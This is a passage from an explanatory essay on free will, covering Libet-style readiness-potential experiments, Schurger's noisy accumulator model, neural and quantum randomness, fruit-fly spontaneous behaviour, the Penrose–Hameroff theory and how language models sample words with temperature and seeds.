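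This correction only replaces a smaller machine with a larger one. To conclude that no machine decides, Bennett and Hacker would need the other part of their view, that words like "decide" apply only to living human beings and to what behaves like them. An AI agent is not part of an animal, so saying that it decided does not confuse a part with a whole. Any problem would be that the agent does not behave enough like a human being. It can compare options, give reasons and change course when someone points out a mistake. But it does not blush, or reach for its last ten-pound note and hesitate, and it has no life in which the decision matters.

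Wittgenstein's standard therefore counts against present machines more than against people, since it takes people as its model. Machines can also meet it to different degrees. A robot that lived among people for years, kept or broke its promises, and had to live with the results would behave much more like a human being, and it would be harder to insist that saying the robot "decides" makes no sense. Bennett and Hacker could reply that the robot still isn't alive, but they would then need to explain why life matters apart from the behaviour that usually comes with it.

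The fallacy can also occur when the whole is an organisation and the part is a model it uses. A bank that refuses someone a loan may say that its model decided, although the bank's staff chose the model, set the threshold for a refusal and arranged for nobody to check the result. The bank is then attributing what it did to one of its parts. This may be the most harmful version of the fallacy, because it takes attention away from people who could have acted differently.

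### Bodies and situations

Supporters of the enactive approach to the mind, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), agree that a brain doesn't think or choose by itself. They hold that a living creature makes sense of its surroundings by moving through them and acting on them, so its mind depends on its body and environment as well as its brain. Unlike Bennett and Hacker's point about the meaning of words, this is a theory of how minds work, and evidence could count against it.

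Shaun Gallagher, a philosopher who shares much of this outlook, applied it to free will in *Where's the Action?* (2006). In Gallagher's example, someone sees a movement in the grass and jumps back before he knows what it is. He then sees that it is a lizard and decides to catch it. Processes in his nervous system explain the jump. To understand the decision, we have to mention the lizard, what he wants with it and what he is doing over the next several seconds. Gallagher concludes that free will has to do with longer actions like this, and that researchers are wrong to look for it in the brief events that control a muscle.

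This is a plausible view of where to look for free will, but it does not show that what we find there is free. A sceptic can trace the man's interest in lizards to his childhood as easily as she can trace a neuron's firing to earlier causes. As an objection to machine agency, the view applies best to a language model that only answers questions and has no continuing situation of its own. An AI agent that spends hours on a task and has to deal with the results of its earlier steps already acts over longer periods, and a robot also has a body. Enactivists who say that even the robot is not an agent usually give the same reason as Jaeger and colleagues, which is that it does not have to keep itself alive.

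## Does the brain decide before the person does?

People who say that the brain decides first often have in mind an experiment by Benjamin Libet, an American neuroscientist, in San Francisco. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reported that people's brains began to prepare a movement before they became aware of wanting to move. Many scientists and some philosophers took this as evidence that conscious decisions do not start our actions. Later researchers have mostly found the same order in simple movements, but they disagree about what the early brain activity is.

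### Libet's clock

The experiment relied on the readiness potential, a signal that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered in 1965. When someone moves at a time of her own choosing, electrodes on her scalp usually pick up a slow build-up of negative voltage that begins a second or more beforehand. The build-up is too faint to make out before a single movement, so researchers record many movements, line up the recordings at the moment the muscle becomes active, and average the voltage leading up to that moment.

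Libet and colleagues studied six college students, but could use little of one student's data because her signal was so weak. Suppose Anna had been a participant. She sits in a lounge chair and watches a spot of light go round a dial once every 2.56 seconds, more than 20 times as fast as the second hand of a clock. After the spot has gone round once, she flexes her right wrist or fingers whenever she feels like it. The experimenters ask her to let the urge come by itself and not to plan ahead. She then reports where the spot was when she first became aware of wanting to move. The experimenters average over a series of 40 such movements to get one readiness potential and one time for the urge.

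Participants reported the urge about 200 milliseconds (ms) before the muscle became active. To see how accurately they used the clock, Libet and colleagues also gave them weak pulses on the hand at random times and asked when they felt them. On average the answers were about 50 ms too early, which would put the urge at about 150 ms before the movement. The readiness potential began well before that in most series. The times here are uncorrected averages, counted back from the start of muscle activity:

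| Movements in the series | Number of series | Readiness potential began | Urge reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some roughly planned in advance | 12 | 1,025 ms | 233 ms | About 800 ms |
| All spontaneous, with the usual build-up | 20 | 535 ms | 192 ms | 343 ms |
| All spontaneous, with a late build-up | 5 | 270 ms | 183 ms | 87 ms |

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "decides" to start the act, or at least to prepare for it, before the person is aware of any decision. But a person can prepare for an action she has not decided on, as a tennis player does when she shifts her weight before she knows where the ball is going. Mele has similarly argued that the early activity may be an urge or a step towards a decision, and that the decision itself may come later. We cannot tell from the order of events which description is right.

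The reported times are also less reliable than the electrical ones. When Libet and colleagues asked participants to time the movement itself rather than the urge, the average answer was 86 ms before the muscle became active. Participants also reported the urge about 50 ms earlier if they had already done a series timing the movement. Errors of this size could hardly account for a gap of 343 ms, but they could account for much of the 87 ms in the last row.

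In 2021, Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese published a meta-analysis of 37 Libet-style studies. Overall, brain activity came first, then the reported urge, then the movement, as Libet had found. But only a handful of small studies had measured the famous interval between the start of the readiness potential and the urge, so its length remained uncertain.

### The power to stop

Libet did not think he had disproved free will. Some participants told him that they had felt an urge to move, suppressed it, and waited for another one. He concluded that a person can consciously veto an act that the brain has started unconsciously. In *Do We Have Free Will?*, Libet (1999) calculated that there are about 100 ms for a veto, because the urge becomes conscious about 150 ms before the muscle acts and the motor cortex has already sent its command by the last 50 ms. He thought that possible actions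 arise unconsciously and the conscious will lets some of them through. He noted with approval that this fits the Ten Commandments, most of which forbid actions.

Libet's recordings could not show what happened before a spontaneous veto, because the computer stored the preceding brain signal only when it detected muscle activity, and a vetoed movement involves none. Libet instead asked people to prepare to move at a set time and then cancel at the last moment. A large readiness potential appeared before they cancelled. This shows that people can prepare a movement without making it, but these participants knew from the start that they would cancel, so they made no fresh decision in the last tenth of a second.

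Libet's own theory of consciousness raises a further difficulty for the veto. He thought that the brain needs about half a second of suitable activity to produce awareness of anything. If so, for Anna to be aware of a veto 100 ms before a movement, the relevant activity would have to begin about 600 ms before the movement, around the time the readiness potential starts. The veto would then also begin unconsciously. Libet replied that awareness of the veto may need earlier activity, but that activity need not determine what she decides. He correctly pointed out that no experiment had ruled this out, but he offered no evidence for it, and it is hard to see why decisions to stop should be exempt from what he had found about decisions to move.

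### Predicting a choice from brain activity

Libet's participants chose when to move, but not what to do. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, published by Soon, Brass and colleagues in 2008, added a choice of hand. Fourteen people each lay in a brain scanner and watched a stream of letters. Whenever they liked, they pressed a button with their left or right hand, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. A computer program looked for patterns of brain activity that differed before left and right presses.

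The program found such patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, and in the parietal cortex, further back. They appeared about seven seconds before the reported decision, or up to ten seconds if one allows for the delay between neural activity and the blood-flow changes a scanner detects. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps control movement, instead predicted *when* people would press, up to five seconds before they decided.

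The early predictions of left or right were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In information theory, a prediction this accurate supplies 0.03 of the one bit needed to settle a two-way choice. The scanner may have missed most of the relevant brain activity, so a better instrument might allow better predictions. But the result fits a slight early leaning towards one side at least as well as it fits a finished decision. Someone who has just pressed left twice, for instance, may lean towards right next time, and her brain may carry traces of the earlier presses. John-Dylan Haynes, who led the research, said in a press release carried by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that nobody yet knew where the final decision was made or whether people could still reverse what these areas had prepared.

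In 2011, Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman recorded directly from 1,019 neurons in 12 epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, while the patients did a version of Libet's task. Over the last second and a half before the reported urge, more and more neurons changed their firing rate, some speeding up and others slowing down. A program could use the activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area to detect the coming decision 700 ms before the reported urge, with over 80% accuracy.

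These recordings make it very unlikely that the early activity is an artefact of measuring through the scalp. But, as in Libet's experiment, the researchers selected only stretches of time that ended in a movement. If the same kind of activity also rises and subsides when no movement follows, its presence before every movement does not show that a decision has been made.

### An accumulator with noise

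Researchers had long modelled perceptual decisions, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, as the build-up of evidence to a threshold. Libet's task provides no evidence to build up, since participants are told not to base the timing of their movement on anything. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed that the brain uses the same mechanism in this task and feeds it mostly with its own background fluctuations.

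Their model tracks one quantity, *x*, which stands for how close the movement system is to acting. In each small step of time, *x* changes by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

The terms have the following meanings:

- *I* is a steady input, the weak pressure to move at some point that comes from having agreed to do the task.
- *k* is the leak. The higher *x* gets, the faster it drains away.
- Δ*t* is the length of the time step.
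- *ξ* is a random number, drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.
- *c* sets the size of the noise.

When *x* reaches a threshold, the system commits itself to moving, and the movement follows shortly afterwards.

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, restate the values that the 2012 model used: *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298. With these numbers we can work out what would happen without noise. The level stops rising when the leak cancels the input, so that *I* = *kx*, and

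*x* = *I*/*k* = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22

Without noise, *x* would rise from zero to about 0.14 after two seconds and 0.20 after five, then approach 0.22. The steady input alone would take it only about three-quarters of the way to 0.298, so Anna would sit in the lounge chair indefinitely.

Noise makes *x* wander above and below 0.22, with a standard deviation of *c*/√(2*k*), or 0.1. The threshold is 0.078 above 0.22, which is less than one standard deviation, so a run of upward fluctuations will eventually carry *x* across. She moves within several seconds rather than several hours because of the input, but whether she moves now or two seconds later depends on the noise.

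### How averaging makes a ramp

This model contains no early decision, yet it produces something that looks much like a readiness potential. The same thing would happen with river levels. Suppose a hydrologist takes 40 occasions on which a river overflowed, lines up the records at the moment of overflow, and averages the water levels on the days before. The average will climb smoothly towards the flood, because the river rises and falls all year and she has selected only the rises that reached the top of the banks. The climb doesn't show that something happened five days earlier to set each flood in motion.

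The average slopes upward because the river's level is usually close to what it was the day before. If the water is at the top of the bank now, it was probably fairly high yesterday and somewhat high the day before. If each day's level were independent of the last, the average would stay flat and then jump. The quantity *x* also tends to stay close to its previous value, because each step adds a little to the level the noise had already reached and the leak removes it only gradually. When researchers line up many runs at the moment of crossing, the average therefore rises in a curve that steepens towards the end, even though many of the individual runs went up and down several times.

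Libet and colleagues had considered a model of this kind in 1983. They answered that some consistent bias in the fluctuations would still have to begin when the averaged readiness potential begins, so the brain would still have started the act then. But as the river example shows, no new influence has to begin when the average starts to rise. The timing of that rise depends on how long the fluctuations typically last and how the researcher selected them.

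If the model is right, it also shrinks the gap between the brain's decision and the reported urge that made Libet's result striking. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene put the commitment to move at about 150 ms before the movement. Their participants, using a clock similar to Libet's, reported the urge an average of 152 ms before it. On this interpretation, the brain decides at roughly the time the person reports deciding.

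### Testing the model

Schurger and his co-authors chose the model's values to fit how long people waited before they moved. They then used the same values to predict the early part of the readiness potential in the 14 participants who showed one. The predicted curve accounted for 96% of the measured curve's variation over time.

A smooth curve is fairly easy to fit, so their second test is more impressive. If the level fluctuates constantly, a person who is suddenly told to move should respond faster when it happens to be high. They interrupted participants at random times with a click that meant "press the button now". In the trials with the fastest third of responses, the voltage had been drifting in the negative direction, as it does in a readiness potential, for at least half a second before the click. In the slowest third, it was significantly less negative. The participants could not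 have been preparing for the click, because they had no way to predict it.

The model still has rivals. Gavenas and colleagues describe linear ballistic accumulation, in which activity rises in a straight line at a speed that varies randomly each time. This model can also reproduce the waiting times and the shape of the curve, but in it the rise before each movement is real and never reverses. Other researchers have found that the brain signal varies less from trial to trial as a self-initiated action approaches, and that this drop is larger than before a cued action. An accumulator can reproduce the drop if its noise also diminishes, but then the fall in noise needs explaining. If some process reliably quietens the brain before an action, that process starts to look like preparation.

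Schurger also revised the model in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018). He argued that the scalp signal may reflect the noise going into the accumulator rather than the level inside it, and that the noise at each moment is correlated with the noise before it. The revised model predicted that the readiness potential would have a different shape after short and long waits, and that people would report earlier urges after long waits. He confirmed both predictions by reanalysing the 2012 recordings. Gavenas and colleagues later tested new participants and did not find the difference in shape.

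It is also unclear what the brain accumulates when it has no evidence to base a decision on. Earlier experiments found that people doing Libet's task are more likely to press the key while breathing out, which suggests that signals from the body contribute. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, tested whether sensations from the moving hand also matter. Before doing the task, 78 people numbed a hand and forearm in 10 °C water for 20 seconds. The researchers expected numbness to slow the build-up and delay both the intention and the movement, but it did not affect either.

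Shum and colleagues also describe a version of the model in which the person sets the threshold and the rate of build-up before a trial begins, to suit the instructions. On this account, Anna's most important decision was agreeing to flex her wrist 40 times at moments she would not plan. She made that decision consciously, minutes before any readiness potential, and the noise only determined when each flex happened, which she had deliberately left open.

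### The point of no return

People can often cancel a movement after its readiness potential has begun, which suggests that the potential does not mark a finished decision. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this in 2016 by having people play a game against a computer. Players earned points by pressing a button while a light was green and lost points if they moved after it turned red. The computer monitored their brain signals and turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. Players failed to stop only when the light changed less than about 200 ms before the movement would have started.

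Early brain activity of this kind therefore does not commit anyone to acting. This fits the accumulator model, in which the level of activity can approach the threshold and fall back, and Libet's belief that people can veto an act. It fits less well with his timing of the veto. People report the urge 150 to 200 ms before they move, so if nobody can stop in the last 200 ms, they become conscious of the urge just as it is too late to stop the movement.

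But the 200 ms includes the time it takes to see a red light and react to it. A person who changes her mind without a signal might be able to stop later than that. The limit also seems to vary with the task. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) estimated that people typing words could no longer stop themselves once they were within 600 to 800 ms of the first keystroke. So we cannot subtract the point of no return measured in one laboratory from the time of the urge reported in another and treat the result as the time available for free will.

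### Decisions that people care about

Libet thought it was an advantage that people have no reason to flex a wrist now rather than a second later, because this removed outside influences and left a pure example of a free act. In 1983 he and his colleagues accepted that conscious deliberation might start other kinds of action. By 1999 he went further and suggested that the final step of "acting now" might work the same way in all voluntary acts. He compared his experiment to Robert Millikan's measurement of the charge on a single electron, which holds for all electrons.

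Uri Maoz and colleagues tested this in 2019. Participants saw the names of two charities or campaigning organisations and pressed a button to choose one. In some trials the choice mattered, because the organisation they picked could receive a donation of $1,000. In others the two organisations would share the money equally whichever one the participant chose. The readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference, but was absent or greatly reduced before the choices that mattered.

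This is strong evidence against assuming that wrist movements represent all decisions in the way that one electron represents all electrons. It doesn't show that people consciously start their important decisions, since other brain processes that the electrodes did not isolate may have come first. But anyone who infers from the readiness potential that nobody consciously decides whom to marry or whether to tell the truth is relying on a signal that may not occur in such decisions. Strawson's cake-buyer, deciding whether to give her last ten pounds to Oxfam, is much more like the participants whose choices mattered than like Libet's participants.

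### Interrupting people before they act

Libet asked people about their urges only after they had moved, and the movement may have distorted their memory. A newer method interrupts people before they move. Gavenas and colleagues asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they liked. On some trials a tone sounded before they pressed, and they had to hold still and say whether they had already been preparing to move.

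The researchers had usable brain recordings from 20 students. The signal before the tone was the same whether or not students said they had been preparing to press the key, and the analysis favoured no difference over some difference by about 11 to 1. A readiness potential did appear when the tone came so late that the student pressed the key anyway. When Gavenas and colleagues combined these trials with those on which students had reported preparing, the average showed a build-up. This may explain why some earlier studies, which had not separated out people who could no longer stop, linked the readiness potential to conscious intention.

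The result does not fit well with the traditional view that the readiness potential begins when the brain unconsciously decides. If that were so, people who hear a tone after it begins should already be preparing, and the signal should differ between the two kinds of answer. But the simplest version of the accumulator model also fails, because it predicts that people will say yes when the level is high. Gavenas and colleagues could match their data only by assuming that the answer depended on whether the level kept rising in the fifth of a second *after* the tone. This is possible, and psychologists use similar models to explain how confident people feel about what they saw. If it is right, the students' answers did not simply report their state when the tone sounded, even though the question had asked for that.

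Huang and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They thought "when did you feel the urge to move?" was a strange question, and looked for one people could answer more naturally. Participants had a minute to type as many members of a category, such as animals, as they could. Sometimes a tone sounded between words, and they had to say whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, which one. The first experiment had 23 participants and the second had 28, with usable brain recordings from 26.

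The interruption kept people from typing the word on time, so Huang and colleagues used each person's usual rhythm to estimate when they would have typed it. By this estimate, people became more likely than not to report an intention about 1.1 seconds before the word in the first experiment and 1.3 seconds in the second. Correcting for bias in the method moved both figures to about 1.8 seconds. All these times are far earlier than Libet's 200 ms. One explanation is that people can access an intention when asked about it well before it is strong enough for them to notice unprompted. If so, Libet's clock measured when people noticed their intentions, which they may already have had for some time.

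Unlike Gavenas and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found a stronger signal resembling the readiness potential when people reported an intention than when they did not. They also found modest evidence that the brain had already begun to prepare the particular hand that would type the first letter. This suggests that the sense of being about to act comes at least partly from the brain's preparation, whereas some followers of the psychologist Daniel Wegner would expect it to be entirely a story that people make up after acting.

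The two studies do not flatly contradict each other. Having a definite word in mind is very different from being vaguely ready to press a key, and searching for a word involves brain activity of its own. The signal in the typing experiment was further forward on the head than the usual readiness potential. It was also larger before the tones than before ordinary typing, although averaging over randomly timed interruptions should have blurred and shrunk it. Until someone runs both tasks on the same people, the safest conclusion is probably that the readiness potential sometimes accompanies an intention people can report, and that nobody has shown it to be the start of one.

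### What the timing means for libertarians

These experiments measure when people become aware of choosing, not whether anything determined the choice. If an undetermined event in Anna's brain starts her wrist movement half a second before she knows about it, the movement begins unconsciously but is still undetermined. Her conscious decision could also come first, with nothing in her brain anticipating it, and yet have been made inevitable by the state of the universe a million years ago. Libet wrote in 1999 that his work had not answered whether natural laws determine our conscious choices, and he thought it reasonable to go on believing that they do not.

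Prediction is more relevant than timing. If a scanner could be used to predict every time which button someone would press ten seconds later, that would be good evidence that the choice was already settled when the scan was made. An accuracy of 60% falls far short of that, but it doesn't support libertarianism either, because crude instruments would also mispredict a deterministic brain. The accumulator model is equally neutral, because its random numbers may stand for undetermined events or for ordinary causes too numerous to track, and the equation works the same way in both cases.

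These results matter more to some libertarians than to others. Pressing left or right for no reason is a clear example of what Balaguer calls a torn decision, which he counts as fully free only if nothing before the conscious choice makes one option more likely. If the early brain activity seen in the scanner actually makes one button 60% likely, such choices are at best partly free by his standard. And if noise crosses a threshold slightly before the person is conscious of choosing, the noise has already determined the timing. Present methods can't establish whether this happens, because the model's crossing and the reported urge both come about 150 ms before the movement, and the reports could easily be wrong by 50 ms.

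These findings are less of a threat to Kane's theory. His two competing neural networks are much like an accumulator, but his example is a businesswoman torn between conscience and ambition, and neither motive is involved in flexing a wrist. If the charity experiment is a guide, her decision might not even produce a readiness potential. Libet's own picture, in which unplanned impulses arise and conscious judgement accepts or rejects them, is closest to the two-stage models of Dennett and Mele. Those models allow what comes to mind to be a matter of chance, so they would lead us to expect an unconscious beginning.

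The experiments most strongly challenge a belief that libertarians and compatibilists can share: that an action is up to someone only if her conscious decision starts it. Anyone who holds this belief needs the accumulator model, or something like it, to be correct, or else has to restrict the claim to decisions that people think about. List's account doesn't depend on this belief. He requires that Anna's intention make the difference to what she does, and it could do that for a second or more before she noticed she had it.

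## Does randomness in a brain or a machine make room for choice?

Schurger's accumulator model works equally well whether or not the brain's noise is determined, but libertarians such as Kane and Balaguer need at least some of that noise to be undetermined. Biologists have measured a lot of randomness in brains, but they can rarely say where it ultimately comes from. Language models also use randomness to pick words, and engineers know exactly where that randomness comes from.

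### Noise, chaos and quantum chance

Noise is variation that a researcher cannot trace to particular causes. In a warm cell, for example, molecules constantly collide, and this thermal motion makes tiny structures behave erratically. Earlier events may still have determined every collision.

Chaos is extreme sensitivity to small differences in a system's starting state. For example, two almost identical states of the atmosphere can lead to quite different weather a few weeks later. But a chaotic system can still be deterministic, meaning that exactly the same starting state always leads to the same result.

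Quantum events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, are the best candidates for events that nothing determines. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), explains the main evidence using a game. Two players who cannot communicate each receive a random 0 or 1, and each answers 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, except that if both received a 1, their answers must differ. Any plan they make in advance wins at most 75% of the time. If each player instead chooses answers by measuring one of a pair of entangled particles, whose results quantum physics links, they can win about 85% of the time. Experiments of this type agree with quantum physics. So unless the particles influence each other faster than light, or some vast conspiracy of earlier causes arranged the whole experiment, nothing fixed the results before the measurements.

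Aaronson thinks this makes physical indeterminism about as well established as evolution. That seems slightly too strong, because Bohmian mechanics is deterministic and makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics, though it requires influences that travel faster than light.

These sources of unpredictability can also work together. If a brain is chaotic, it might amplify a single quantum event until the event changes what a person does. Libertarians who hold that the decision itself involves chance need something like this to happen at the moment the person decides.

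### How reliable are neurons?

Ion channels are pores in a neuron's membrane that let charged atoms through and so control whether the neuron fires. According to *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels*, thermal motion switches a channel between states in less than a millionth of a second. The physiologist Braun (2021), in *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology*, writes that voltage and chemical signals set only the probability that a channel is open, and that nobody has found a pattern in the timing. Because the randomness depends strongly on temperature, he attributes it to thermal motion and sees no need to bring in quantum physics.

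This noise partly averages out across many channels. If there are 100 channels and each is open half the time, about 50 will be open at any moment, give or take 5. With 1,000 channels, about 500 will be open, give or take 16, so the typical fluctuation falls from 10% of the average to about 3%. Braun points out that even a small fluctuation can determine whether a neuron fires if the neuron is already close to its threshold. According to *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing*, however, a neuron's voltage fluctuates by only millionths of a volt without input from other neurons, whereas most models that give noise a role in the brain require fluctuations of thousandths of a volt.

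The release of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries a signal from one neuron to the next, is much less reliable. When a signal reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the synapse often releases nothing. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* puts the probability of release between 0.2 and 0.8 in the central nervous system, and towards the low end in living animals. For one type of large cortical neuron, *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates of about 50% in slices of brain tissue and about 10% in a living brain. If signals reach ten such synapses at once and each acts independently, the chance that none of them releases anything is about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰) using the slice estimate and about 35% (0.9¹⁰) using the living-brain estimate.

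Nolte and colleagues built this unreliability into a computer model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the model's complete state and restarted it twice from there, as in van Inwagen's replay, changing only the random numbers that represented molecular noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as in unrelated runs.

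The researchers then fixed the random numbers, which made the model deterministic, and added a single extra signal in one neuron. The activity diverged again, more slowly but eventually almost as far. So the model is chaotic even without chance, and an observer could not tell from variation in its activity whether chance was involved. Even the "random" numbers in the first test came from an ordinary computer program. The model as a whole could also be reliable despite its noisy parts. When it received signals like those from the senses, many of its neurons fired at the same moment in every run, to within a few milliseconds.

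*Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (Rolls, 2012) shows that in models of decision-making networks, the random timing of signals before the options appear can influence which one is chosen. It is unknown whether quantum events contribute to this effect. Aaronson quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody yet knows how much of the randomness in neurons is amplified quantum fluctuation and how much is ordinary molecular noise.

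### Fruit flies with nothing to see

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues asked what animals do when nothing around them changes. They glued each fruit fly to a hook on a meter that measured its attempts to turn, then let the fly beat its wings inside a drum for 30 minutes. Thirteen flies saw only an even white wall, 13 could steer a single black stripe around the drum, and 13 could steer an evenly dashed pattern.

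The flies facing the white wall kept making sharp turns, although nothing prompted them. There were more long gaps between turns than there would have been if simple noise had triggered the turns at a steady average rate, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. Maye and colleagues then tried a model in which the average rate itself varied at random. It produced a similar mixture of short and long gaps, but it could not reproduce their order. In the flies, the length of each gap depended partly on earlier ones, so their brains were keeping some trace of what they had done.

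Finally, the researchers used part of each recording to predict the rest. Their predictions improved when they used nonlinear equations, in which a small cause can have a disproportionately large effect. When they simulated a nonlinear system, they found the same improvement only if they set the system to be unstable. They concluded that the fly brain has a mechanism that starts turns by itself and is highly sensitive to small differences.

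This is good evidence that the turns were not just noise, but it is not evidence against determinism. Maye and colleagues call the flies' behaviour "indeterminate" because nobody could predict it exactly, but they say that the mechanism may well be deterministic. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes a fully deterministic robot controller that produces varied, spontaneous-looking behaviour whose source an observer cannot identify.

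The empty drum may also make flies seem more spontaneous than they are. In *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013) found that a single feature of what free-flying flies saw could explain 93% of their turning decisions.

Björn Brembs (2010), who helped run the experiment, drew on it in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* to argue that free will is a biological trait that animals have to different degrees and that it doesn't require consciousness. He thinks evolution has given brains control over how variable their behaviour is, because predictable animals tend to get eaten. The tentacled snake, for example, startles a fish on one side so that it flees into the snake's mouth, whereas a cockroach escapes at an angle that predators can't anticipate. Brembs favours a two-stage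 model like those of Dennett and Mele.

Brembs also cites an observation by the geneticist Seymour Benzer, who put flies at one end of a tube and a light at the other. Some ran to the light and others did not. When he retested the two groups separately, the same percentage of each group ran to the light, which suggests that the flies did not simply come in two types, one that always ran and one that never did. *Collective action or individual choice* (Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical split in a similar test as 70% towards the light and 30% into the dark.

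Brembs is confident that brains can choose differently given identical circumstances *and history*. Experiments that test the same fly twice cannot show this, because the first test is part of the fly's history by the time of the second. He does not think it matters whether the small disturbances that brains amplify are quantum or thermal, and he writes that there isn't enough data to say how large the quantum share is. That view is reasonable if free will is flexible, self-started behaviour, but a libertarian can't share it, because if every disturbance had a sufficient cause, the fly could not have turned the other way.

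### What it would take to show that a choice was undetermined

No current experiment can show that Anna's choice of the book was undetermined, because nobody can return her brain to exactly the same state and let her choose again. Asking her again tomorrow would be a different test, because she would remember today's choice. Even a very advanced brain scanner would be limited by the no-cloning theorem, which implies that no procedure can exactly copy an unknown quantum state.

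Statistical tests of her past choices would not help either. A computer program that follows a fixed rule can produce numbers that pass such tests, so a record that looks random may have a deterministic source. The game with entangled particles avoids this problem by comparing two systems that cannot communicate, but nobody knows how to set up such a comparison for a person's decision.

An experimenter who found a quantum event in Anna's brain would still have to show that it tipped the decision. Aaronson imagines a single photon that slightly alters the paths of a few molecules near one ion channel, which then opens and makes a neuron fire. He asks whether such a change would take seconds, hours or days to affect behaviour. The answer matters to libertarians because, if amplification took hours, the undetermined event would have happened before Anna started to deliberate. That might suit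 a two-stage model, but it would not satisfy Balaguer's condition that the decision be undetermined at the moment of choice.

The same ignorance limits what determinists can claim, because an experimenter who cannot repeat a brain state cannot show that it would always lead to the same choice.

### Penrose and Hameroff's alternative to chance

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks the important thing about the brain's physics is that no computer could simulate all of it, rather than that it involves chance. He starts from the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. Penrose thinks human mathematicians can see that the statement is true. He concludes that their understanding does not consist in following an algorithm, so the brain must use some physical process that a computer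 could not simulate. Critics usually reply that a mathematician can see that the statement is true only if she knows the rules are consistent, and she may not know this about whatever rules govern her own thinking.

A process can be non-computable without being random, because a law could fix every outcome even though no program could calculate them. So adding a source of chance to a computer would not give it the non-computable thinking that Penrose thinks people have. His theory also gives libertarians less support than it may appear to, because a non-computable choice could still be fully determined.

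Penrose looks for the process in quantum physics. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being in two places at once. He suggests that gravity makes large superpositions collapse into a single state in a non-computable way. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, proposed that this happens in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In their joint theory, orchestrated objective reduction, moments of consciousness occur when superpositions involving many microtubules collapse.

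For this to work, the superpositions must survive long enough to matter. Contact with the surroundings normally destroys them (decoherence). In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how quickly this happens. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would each be both inside and outside the cell. A single collision with a neighbouring molecule is enough to destroy an ion's superposition. Tegmark calculated survival times between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰ seconds for neurons and microtubules. The brain processes relevant to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the longest survival time is at least 10 billion times too short.

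Hameroff and two colleagues replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark's assumptions don't fit their theory, and that corrected estimates give survival times comparable to the timescales of the relevant processes. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, find the theory incompatible with decoherence but think Tegmark was wrong to rule out every important quantum process in the brain.

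Later experiments have tested parts of the theory. The simplest version predicts that gravitational collapse produces faint radiation, and physicists have found less than it predicts. This counts against that version but not against versions that predict no radiation. Experiments on animals suggest that anaesthetics may act partly on microtubules. Even if they do, that would not show that microtubules contain superpositions, let alone ones that do anything non-computable.

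Tegmark's calculation does not undermine Kane's or Balaguer's account, although it is sometimes taken to refute every appeal to quantum physics in discussions of free will. Both accounts require undetermined outcomes but not long-lived superpositions. When decoherence destroys a superposition, one outcome or another still appears, and on the standard reading nothing determines which.

### How a language model picks its next word

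A language model produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Suppose Anna asks her AI agent to recommend something for the evening, and the model has written "I suggest the". To simplify, suppose only "film" and "book" could come next. The model then does the following:

1. It calculates a score for each word from the text so far, say 2 for "film" and 1 for "book".
2. It divides each score by a setting called the temperature, *T*.
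3. It turns the results into probabilities. The probability of "film" is e^(2/*T*) / (e^(2/*T*) + e^(1/*T*)), where e is about 2.718.
4. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, and writes "film" if the number is below that probability and "book" otherwise.

At a temperature of 1, the probability of "film" is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5, step 2 doubles the scores to 4 and 2, and the probability rises to 54.6/(54.6 + 7.39), or 0.88. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the word with the highest score approaches 1.

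The random number normally comes from a fixed rule that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. If engineers use the same seed and keep the rest of the computation the same, the model makes the same choice every time. Keeping the computation the same takes care, because chips may add long lists of numbers in a different order on different runs. This changes the rounding slightly, which can change the choice when two options are nearly tied.

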